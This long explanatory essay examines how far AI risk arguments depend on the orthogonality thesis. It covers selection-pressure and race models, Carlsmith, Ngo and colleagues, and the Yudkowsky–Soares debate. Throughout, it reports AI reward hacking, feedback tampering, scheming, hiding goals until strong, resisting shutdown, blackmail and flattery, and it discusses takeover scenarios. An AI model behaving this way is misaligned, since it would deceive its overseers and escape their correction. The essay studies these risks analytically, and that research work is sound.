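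Yudkowsky answered that a 5 percent loss in efficiency would hardly matter. He argued that an AI with human values and 95 percent efficiency should be able to colonize other galaxies as well as any rival, and should be at little disadvantage even if AI improved slowly and many projects were competing. Christiano mostly agreed and used a toy model to estimate the damage.

### A race between two projects

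In the model, two projects compete, and the more productive one, which is partly a matter of luck, takes over the world. Christiano supposed that productivity follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical level. A project with a 5 percent disadvantage in productivity then has about a 48 percent chance of winning.

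He didn't show the calculation, but it is short. Let the two projects' productivities be

A = 0.95 × 2^*X* and B = 2^*Y*,

where *X* and *Y* are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Project A wins if *X* − *Y* is greater than 0.074, because 2^0.074 is the 1/0.95 it needs to make up. The difference between two such draws has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414, so

P(A wins) = Φ(−0.074/1.414) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.479.

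The handicap barely changes the odds because it is tiny compared with the effect of luck. In the same model, larger losses of efficiency lower the odds much more.

| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | Practically zero |

The last two rows illustrate what Christiano called his bigger worry in practice, that people could easily use sloppy arguments to conclude that one approach to AI was 10 percent as effective as another when it was really 0.0001 percent as effective. He therefore preferred to aim for no loss, unless that proved impossible.

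Several changes to the model make even a 5 percent loss more serious:

- **Less luck.** If productivity typically varied by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the weaker project's chance would fall to 35 percent.
- **More rivals.** With ten projects, a 5 percent disadvantage cuts one project's chance from 10 percent to about 8.9 percent. That is a loss of 11 percent of its chance, compared with 4 percent when it has a single rival.
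- **A longer race.** Luck tends to even out over time. If each project's luck changed every round and its gains compounded, the weaker project would have a 30 percent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and a 5 percent chance after 1,000.

Christiano named all three effects but gave no figures for them. Given his other views, he guessed that the overall cost might be tenths of a percent, and he hoped the world could avoid even that by coordinating a little.

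Long competition is the most important case for predicting which goals AIs will have. A paperclip maximizer that is 95 percent efficient meets Yudkowsky's standard, so the thesis could be true by his definition even if paperclip maximizers lost nearly every sufficiently long competition.

### Skills that only suit one goal

The forum essay *Orthogonality is expensive* is about whether a finished AI can switch between goals while it is running, not whether people can build an AI with any goal. Its author admitted to needing a better word than "orthogonality".

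Some AI systems have a model of the world, a planner and a separate reward function. Developers can give such a system a new goal by replacing the reward function and leaving the rest alone, but the system has to take time to plan before it acts. Many other systems learn directly which actions earn a reward. They can act faster because they don't have to plan, but they may do very badly at a new task because they ignored everything that didn't affect their old reward.

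Developers often choose the less flexible design because planning every action from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation. The author therefore expects most real systems to be a compromise between flexibility and efficiency.

This argument is about the resources a system needs to be able to pursue many goals. It suggests that developers can't always change a finished system's goal without losing some of its skills. It doesn't show that some goals take more resources to instill than others, since a system specialized in making paperclips could require no more than one specialized in an equally difficult task.

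A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that language models are good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have, because they learned from human text, and guesses that some of this flexibility survives reinforcement learning. If so, it may take less training to make a model pursue a human goal, whether a bad one like revenge or a good one like charity, than to make it care about something no writer has ever wanted.

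### Land and Taylor

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* set off a dispute over what the thesis means, and it goes further than any of these arguments. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, but predicts that competition will favor AIs that value intelligence itself and keep their options open. The argument draws on the philosopher Nick Land and on Taylor.

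Land rejects the division between final goals and means. He argues that nature has only produced final goals by exaggerating things that began as means. For example, eating keeps animals alive, but people also eat for pleasure. Intelligence helps with almost everything, so he expects the most capable agents to want more of it for its own sake. He describes the relation between intelligence and goals as diagonal instead of orthogonal, because he thinks goals change in a definite direction as intelligence increases.

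In Land's version of Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi and the pill, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks that refusing it means trusting something more than intelligence, and that people who refuse will eventually lose to people who don't. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would regret. Even if the people who took the pill defeated him, that wouldn't show that they had better values.

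Taylor's position lies between Land's and Yudkowsky's. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. One of her reasons is that rivals can exploit inconsistent preferences. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example of the parrot, the goldfish and the hamster, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it has its original pet back and less money. An agent could have these preferences, but they would fit poorly with great intelligence.

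Taylor's other main reason is that intelligent agents revise their picture of the world. "Paperclip" is a natural category for an office worker, but less so for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. She guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which makes her nearly a diagonalist. Taken literally as a statistical angle, that would be a correlation of 0.999, but she says it is unclear what question her guess answers.

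*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on Taylor's idea that goals and beliefs are entangled and Land's idea that goals move toward intelligence. Land's idea needs much more support, because an agent's values could change every time it became more intelligent without moving toward anything in particular.

### Why competition might favor intelligence

The essay supports the claim about direction with an argument about natural selection. A paperclip maximizer that hoped to win an open competition would have to do several things at once:

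- learn enough science, economics and strategy to beat everyone else;
- keep a clear idea of what a paperclip is as its understanding of physics changed;
- go on wanting paperclips after realizing that the goal was an accident of its training;
- refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable;
- hold off rivals that were pursuing general capability directly.

The author thinks the goal of making paperclips gives an AI extra work that a goal of intelligence wouldn't, because the AI must keep translating between the world as it is and the human concept of a paperclip. The author also argues that because intelligence helps an animal adapt to any environment, while a claw helps it in one, selection should favor agents that keep improving their intelligence.

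The essay uses humans as its main evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable. People evolved an urge to explore the next valley, and some of them now map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This is reasonable evidence that goals can change, but weaker evidence that selection favors the change. The essay's other examples of people departing from what evolution selected for include monasteries and birth control, neither of which leads people to have more descendants.

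One reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubted that the smartest agents would win. The reader argued that ants are very successful without being clever, and that small programs could reproduce using very few resources and copy useful tricks from each other. Many simple, fast-changing agents might then beat a few highly intelligent ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That is probably true of ants, but a swarm of programs could change much faster than ants can.

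Which goals spread also depends on who selects the AIs. AIs now spread when companies release them and customers pay for them. This favors whatever pleases graders and buyers, as it did with OpenAI's o3, which came to side with the grader. The essay's prediction applies to a later period, when AIs improve themselves and compete with little human control.

### Pursuing the same means for any goal

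The usual reply is based on instrumental convergence. Intelligence and resources are useful for making paperclips, so a paperclip maximizer can pursue both for as long as it needs to and make its paperclips later.

Suppose two AIs can each double their resources every year by reinvesting everything. If one of them uses a tenth of its resources to make paperclips each year and reinvests the rest, after 20 years it will have only 12 percent as much as its rival. A patient paperclip maximizer would reinvest everything until it was safe to make paperclips, and until then it would keep pace with its rival.

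An AI that values intelligence for its own sake would also have to put off pursuing that goal to stay competitive. If it spends a tenth of its resources each year on beautiful theorems that don't help it compete, it falls behind as fast as an AI that spends the same share on any other goal that doesn't help it compete. Thinking uses energy and time, so competition favors thinking only as long as the benefits outweigh the resources used. An agent that wanted to think for its own sake might easily think more than that.

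*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an AI can seek knowledge and resources without valuing them for their own sake, but argues that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises. Its case against the patient paperclip maximizer therefore rests mostly on the overhead of translation and the chance that the machine will stop valuing paperclips.

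Nobody has measured how much computing translation takes, but it could be very little. If a machine used a thousandth of its computing to keep track of what counts as a paperclip, its chance of winning Christiano's race would be 49.96 percent, and still about 49 percent after 1,000 rounds.

The claim that the machine would lose interest in its goal is also doubtful. The author argues that a machine reflective enough to conquer the world would notice that its goal was a training accident, but it could notice this and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they go on loving them. A better reason to expect the goal to change is that real neural networks are messy, and their goals may drift whether or not the machine chooses to change them.

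Defenders of the thesis can reply more simply that it concerns minds someone could design, not minds that develop under competition. This reply protects the thesis, but anyone predicting what AIs will be like still has to address the essay's argument.

### An early winner

A single AI might take control before selection has had much effect. Suppose 99 percent of AI resources belong to systems with narrow goals and 1 percent to systems that value intelligence, and that the second group grows 5 percent faster each round. The second group would need about 94 rounds to catch up. After 10 rounds it would still have only 1.6 percent of the total, so an AI that took control at that point would probably have a narrow goal, and it could then prevent further competition.

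The author calls this possibility the real crux, and argues that even a winner would have to keep watching for new threats, repairing itself, managing a vast territory and controlling its own descendants, all of which take intelligence. In the comments, the author adds that Rome and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world but still faced pressure to adapt.

This shows that a winner would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would come to value intelligence above paperclips. It could do all that work for the sake of paperclips. Empires are also an imperfect comparison, because they depended on officials and soldiers who wanted different things and eventually died. An AI that could make exact copies of itself might keep its power and its goal for much longer.

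### What would count against the prediction

To its credit, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists five findings that would count against its argument:

1. Increasingly capable models perfectly keep the goals they were trained on, even when their picture of the world changes a great deal.
2. Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with, and don't drift toward expanding their options.
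3. Agents that optimize for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
4. Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
5. A single AI locks in a narrow goal before selection can act.

The third would be the easiest to investigate now, because researchers could run such contests in simulations. The first is too strict, because it requires a model to keep its original goal perfectly, and a model that kept its goal nearly intact would also count against the essay's prediction. The fifth would settle the matter too late to be useful. The list also gives no numbers or dates, and one sympathetic reader had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on.

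### The winners need not be kind

The author doesn't claim that the winning goals would be good for people. He or she writes that a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive", and denies in the comments arguing that peaceful coexistence is likely. A machine that wanted ever more intelligence could use the Earth's matter and energy for computers as readily as a paperclip maximizer would use them for paperclips. The author also takes seriously the danger that cruder systems with access to laboratories, money and hacking tools could do enormous harm before any long contest began.

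The author is more hopeful about what would replace us, conceding that human values are fragile but doubting that value can exist only where humans or their values survive. A universe full of growing understanding might be worth something, even if one full of paperclips would not. Someone could accept this and still want to prevent our replacement, since people might be gone from either universe.

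The selection argument also suggests that competition would put benevolent AIs at a disadvantage. If preserving the concept of a paperclip is a burden for an AI as its understanding of physics changes, preserving the concept of human welfare is probably a greater one. Caring for people would also use resources, and an AI couldn't postpone it until after it had won, as it could with making paperclips. These disadvantages would matter much less if governments and companies limited the competition between AIs, as Christiano hoped they would.

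## How much current arguments for AI risk rely on the thesis

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom based his case for AI risk on two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. More recent arguments start from how companies train AI, and some of the best known don't mention orthogonality. You can test how much an argument depends on the orthogonality thesis by removing the thesis and checking which claims still have support.

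One reader's outline of the core argument in *Superintelligence* has six steps:

1. People could build an AI much smarter than themselves.
2. It could then improve itself, slowly or quickly.
3. It could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
4. Because of the orthogonality thesis, its goals would not necessarily suit humans.
5. Because of instrumental convergence, an AI whose goals didn't suit humans would probably take over.
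6. Tests can't rule this out, because the AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop.

The reader, who was defending the book, admitted that so many "could"s don't necessarily add up to a high probability. The fourth step establishes only a "not necessarily", and the fifth matters only if the AI's goals turn out badly. Bostrom fills that gap in chapter 8 by claiming that simple goals are easier to build, a claim that doesn't depend on the thesis. Without the thesis, though, Bostrom would have no answer to readers who expect a superintelligence to outgrow a silly goal as it becomes wiser.

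### Goals that go with reward

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, complained that most earlier writing on the danger used abstract concepts and ignored modern machine learning. They assume that developers first train a large model to predict data, then reward it for behavior that people rate highly. Their premise about likely goals is that, other things equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it goes with reward. They give three reasons why a bad goal might do so:

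- **People consistently reward the wrong thing.** If supervisors reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, a model that tries to be convincing will earn more than one that tries to be truthful.
- **The model fixates on the feedback itself.** It might want the supervisor to record a high number. This could happen even if people chose the rewards perfectly, because tampering with the record earns a high reward whatever the task.
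- **A goal accompanies reward by accident.** Many tasks require resources, so training might teach a model to want resources for their own sake.

In one experiment, people rewarded a program for grabbing a ball with a claw. The program learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grabbing the ball.

People who argue that AI is risky also expect models to extend their goals to new situations. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too. If a bad goal extended in the same way, the model could pursue it over longer periods and through larger plans. It would then have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

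The argument requires that capability doesn't guarantee good goals, but not that almost *every* goal is compatible with intelligence. Ngo and colleagues have their own reason for believing that capability doesn't guarantee good goals. They argue that the training algorithm selects a model's goals, favoring high reward and perhaps simplicity, but not goodness as such. The model doesn't choose its goals by working out what its developers wanted. This claim covers one way of building AI, so it is much narrower than the orthogonality thesis and much more useful for forecasting.

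They accept that a model might learn good goals alongside bad ones, and that the good ones might prevent serious harm. But suppose a model wants to be honest and also to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours and it searches inventively enough for ways to profit, it will probably find schemes that it considers honest but we don't.

### Carlsmith's two arguments

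Carlsmith's report on power-seeking avoids relying on the idea that an AI maximizes a utility function. Its premise about likely goals is that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that are tempting to deploy, and Carlsmith thought this 40 percent likely. The orthogonality thesis is equally compatible with an estimate of 4 percent or 90 percent. His reasons for the estimate don't depend on the thesis, but without it he would have less to say to someone who put the figure near zero because they expected any very capable system to be wise.

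*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes claims similar to Carlsmith's premises and assesses the evidence for some of them. It adds the claim that some AIs will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim on existing models, but they can't learn much about it from the fact that an agent with a given goal is possible.

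Carlsmith's argument about scheming depends more on the thesis's claim that almost any goal is possible, because it relies on the number of goals that could lead an AI to scheme. If high intelligence ruled out most of those goals, there would be fewer possible kinds of schemer.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is the best-known recent case for doom. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment on the forum LessWrong, treats the orthogonality thesis as background that a competent reviewer should already know. It uses the thesis to support both halves of a single point, that a superintelligence could have alien goals and that it could also have good ones. The reviewer thinks the main dispute is about how hard alignment is, and traces the book's pessimism to three beliefs:

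- Human values are a tiny target among all possible goals.
- Current training methods aim badly.
- Alignment resembles engineering problems such as launching a space probe, where you often can't repair a mistake after launch.

The second belief comes from the book's slogan that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Engineers write the program that trains a model, but they don't write or fully understand the billions of numbers that training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants. It gave them a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, and humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

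The book describes a hypothetical chatbot called Mink, which its developers train to delight users so that they will pay higher fees. Once Mink is powerful, strings of nonsense might satisfy it better than delighted users do, much as a sweetener can satisfy us without feeding us.

The book's premise about likely goals is that training produces complicated goals that nobody intended. The If Anyone Builds It website says these are the only goals that are disproportionately easy to instill with gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by many small adjustments. In 2014, Bostrom expected nearly the opposite, arguing that simple goals such as calculating pi would be the easiest to build. The orthogonality thesis is equally compatible with both forecasts, and the website notes that the claim about gradient descent isn't related to the thesis.

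In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the thesis to answer one objection, that a smart machine would find a pointless goal stupid and choose a better one. They describe intelligent birds who feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. The birds aren't making a mistake that more intelligence would fix. A page of the book's online supplement, *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, applies the same reasoning to people who become kinder as they reflect. It says they are moving toward what they already want to want, and that an AI would probably want to want something strange.

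*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to AI risk, never names the thesis but makes the same point when it says that an AI could answer an ethics test as its developers wished without having human values. It also draws on the breadth of possible goals, saying that most of them would be very bad for us, just as most lottery tickets lose. This is a counting argument. Lottery tickets have equal chances because of how people run lotteries, but possible AI goals may not be equally likely.

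Soares didn't mention orthogonality either in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (October 2025). His basic argument was that people grow AIs without being able to make them care about good things. He gave the example of chatbots that invent court cases even after users tell them to admit when they don't know something. He guessed that a drive to write like a real lawyer, left over from learning to predict text, was overpowering the instruction. He called instrumental convergence "a central part of the argument" when the interviewer asked about it by name. The interviewer never asked about orthogonality, so its omission is only weak evidence of what Soares thinks matters.

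### The charge that the book lacks evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, made the sharpest criticism of the book's forecast in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that the chapter on why training would produce alien goals contains an 800-word dialogue between aliens and a long story about Mink, but almost no research on real models. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, though they don't expect direct evidence about a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

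The online supplement lists six kinds of real AI misbehavior, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognizably human vices, which fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They accept that today's friendly chatbots could logically be hiding goals "completely orthogonal to human goals". But they argue that nobody should believe this without specific evidence, just as nobody should assume that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

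Soares had answered a similar complaint on the podcast. Suppose people wonder whether a man would be a good dictator, so they put him in charge of a village for a week. He behaves well, but a decent man and a patient tyrant would both do that. If both would be equally likely to behave well, someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that he was a tyrant should still think so at the end of the week.

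This is a good reply to people who are reassured by polite chatbots, but it doesn't show how to arrive at the 20 percent. Soares relies on theory, misbehavior in current models and a comparison with evolution, which his critics reject. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution could only change a person's genes, which contain nothing the person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a child's upbringing. A child will probably think it immoral to lend money at interest if everyone around them does.

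Other critics also object to comparing AI training to evolution. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares it to selective breeding instead, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. *IABIED Book Review* defends the comparison on one point. When developers use human feedback, they often train a separate model of what people like, then train the AI to satisfy it. That resembles evolution giving us fixed drives that shape what we learn. But developers can replace the model of what people like when it causes the AI to learn the wrong behavior.

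A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* thought the argument about alien goals was a distraction, because humans want different things, often selfish ones, and so a single superintelligent human could be a disaster too. If so, human-like misbehavior in AI is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. A forecast of danger would then need little of the orthogonality thesis, only that intelligence can go with selfishness, which few people doubt.

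Since Barnett and colleagues published their essay, the experiments on o3 and the break-in at Hugging Face have strengthened the evidence that capable models can pursue high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. But the essay had already named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. It denied that such problems support the claim that extinction is nearly certain, and the newer evidence doesn't settle whether they do.

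### Whether the thesis is necessary or redundant

Some critics think the thesis is true but too weak to matter, since it is consistent with any probability of disaster. One forum commenter compares it to the claim that alien animals could logically be any height, which gives us no reason to expect arbitrarily tall ones.

Tarsney, by contrast, counts the thesis as one of the premises that the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe needs.

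Both views are partly right. Anyone who believes that a superintelligence will probably have harmful goals must accept that it could have them, but they don't have to argue for that possibility separately. An engineer who shows that a bridge will probably collapse doesn't need to first prove that bridges can collapse, except to someone who thinks they can't.

A forecast also depends on much less than the whole thesis. Suppose superintelligence were incompatible with 999 of every 1,000 goals, including making paperclips. The thesis would be false, but the danger could remain if the compatible goals included getting high scores at any cost and training tended to produce that goal.

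| Argument | Premise about likely goals | What deleting the thesis would remove |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Simple goals are easier to build | The answer to people who expect wisdom to bring good values |
| Ngo and colleagues | Training favors goals that go with reward, and some of these are bad | Very little, because they argue separately that capability doesn't bring good goals |
| Carlsmith on power-seeking | Safe systems may be much harder to build than tempting, dangerous ones | A reply to people who think very capable systems must be wise |
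| Carlsmith on scheming | Many long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme | A reason to think that so many goals are open to a capable AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training produces complicated goals that nobody intended | The answer to one objection, and some support for calling good goals a tiny target |

Arguments from instrumental convergence also depend on a premise about which goals are likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the familiar argument that agents with many different goals would resist being switched off. That conclusion is harder to reach when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe would also ruin many of the things an agent might want. One could rescue the argument by assuming either that agents place no value on human welfare for its own sake or that their other goals often outweigh the catastrophe. The orthogonality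 thesis implies only that such agents are possible, so predicting them requires a separate reason to think they are likely.

### Authors who still rely on it

Some recent academic papers still give the thesis a prominent place. The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* lists it first among six reasons why alignment is hard, ahead of instrumental convergence and Goodhart's law. Strictly, the thesis is a reason why alignment won't happen by itself, and whether alignment is hard once people try depends on the other reasons.

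*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the thesis to argue that wisdom, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, is separate from intelligence. It adds that orthogonality "bites hardest" in superintelligent systems. The thesis applies equally at every level of intelligence, but a more capable system can do far more damage with a bad goal.

Some critics also still treat the thesis as essential to arguments for AI risk. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects paperclip scenarios by attacking the thesis, but that wouldn't refute Ngo and colleagues, who expect a model's goals to come from the same training as its abilities. Thorstad's 2026 criticism instead targets instrumental convergence.

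People also still make the mistake that the thesis was meant to correct. *Solace*, a paper by an AI commentator, argues that the one in 10,000 children with the highest IQs tend to be unusually sensitive to moral questions, and that superintelligence will likewise lean toward kindness. Even if the pattern is real, those children have human emotions and a human upbringing, so it may not carry over to machines. But the thesis can't refute a claim that machines will only "lean toward" kindness. A full answer would have to discuss how people train the machines.

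These examples can't show how often authors cite the thesis overall, but they do show that it hasn't lost weight throughout the literature, although MIRI now gives it less weight when introducing the subject to the public. The decline is clearer in how much the arguments need the thesis. Ngo and colleagues can explain why a capable model might have bad goals without first surveying every possible mind, which Bostrom could not easily do before anyone knew how such systems would be trained. But this change is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom's 2014 forecast already depended on a separate claim about which goals are easiest to build.
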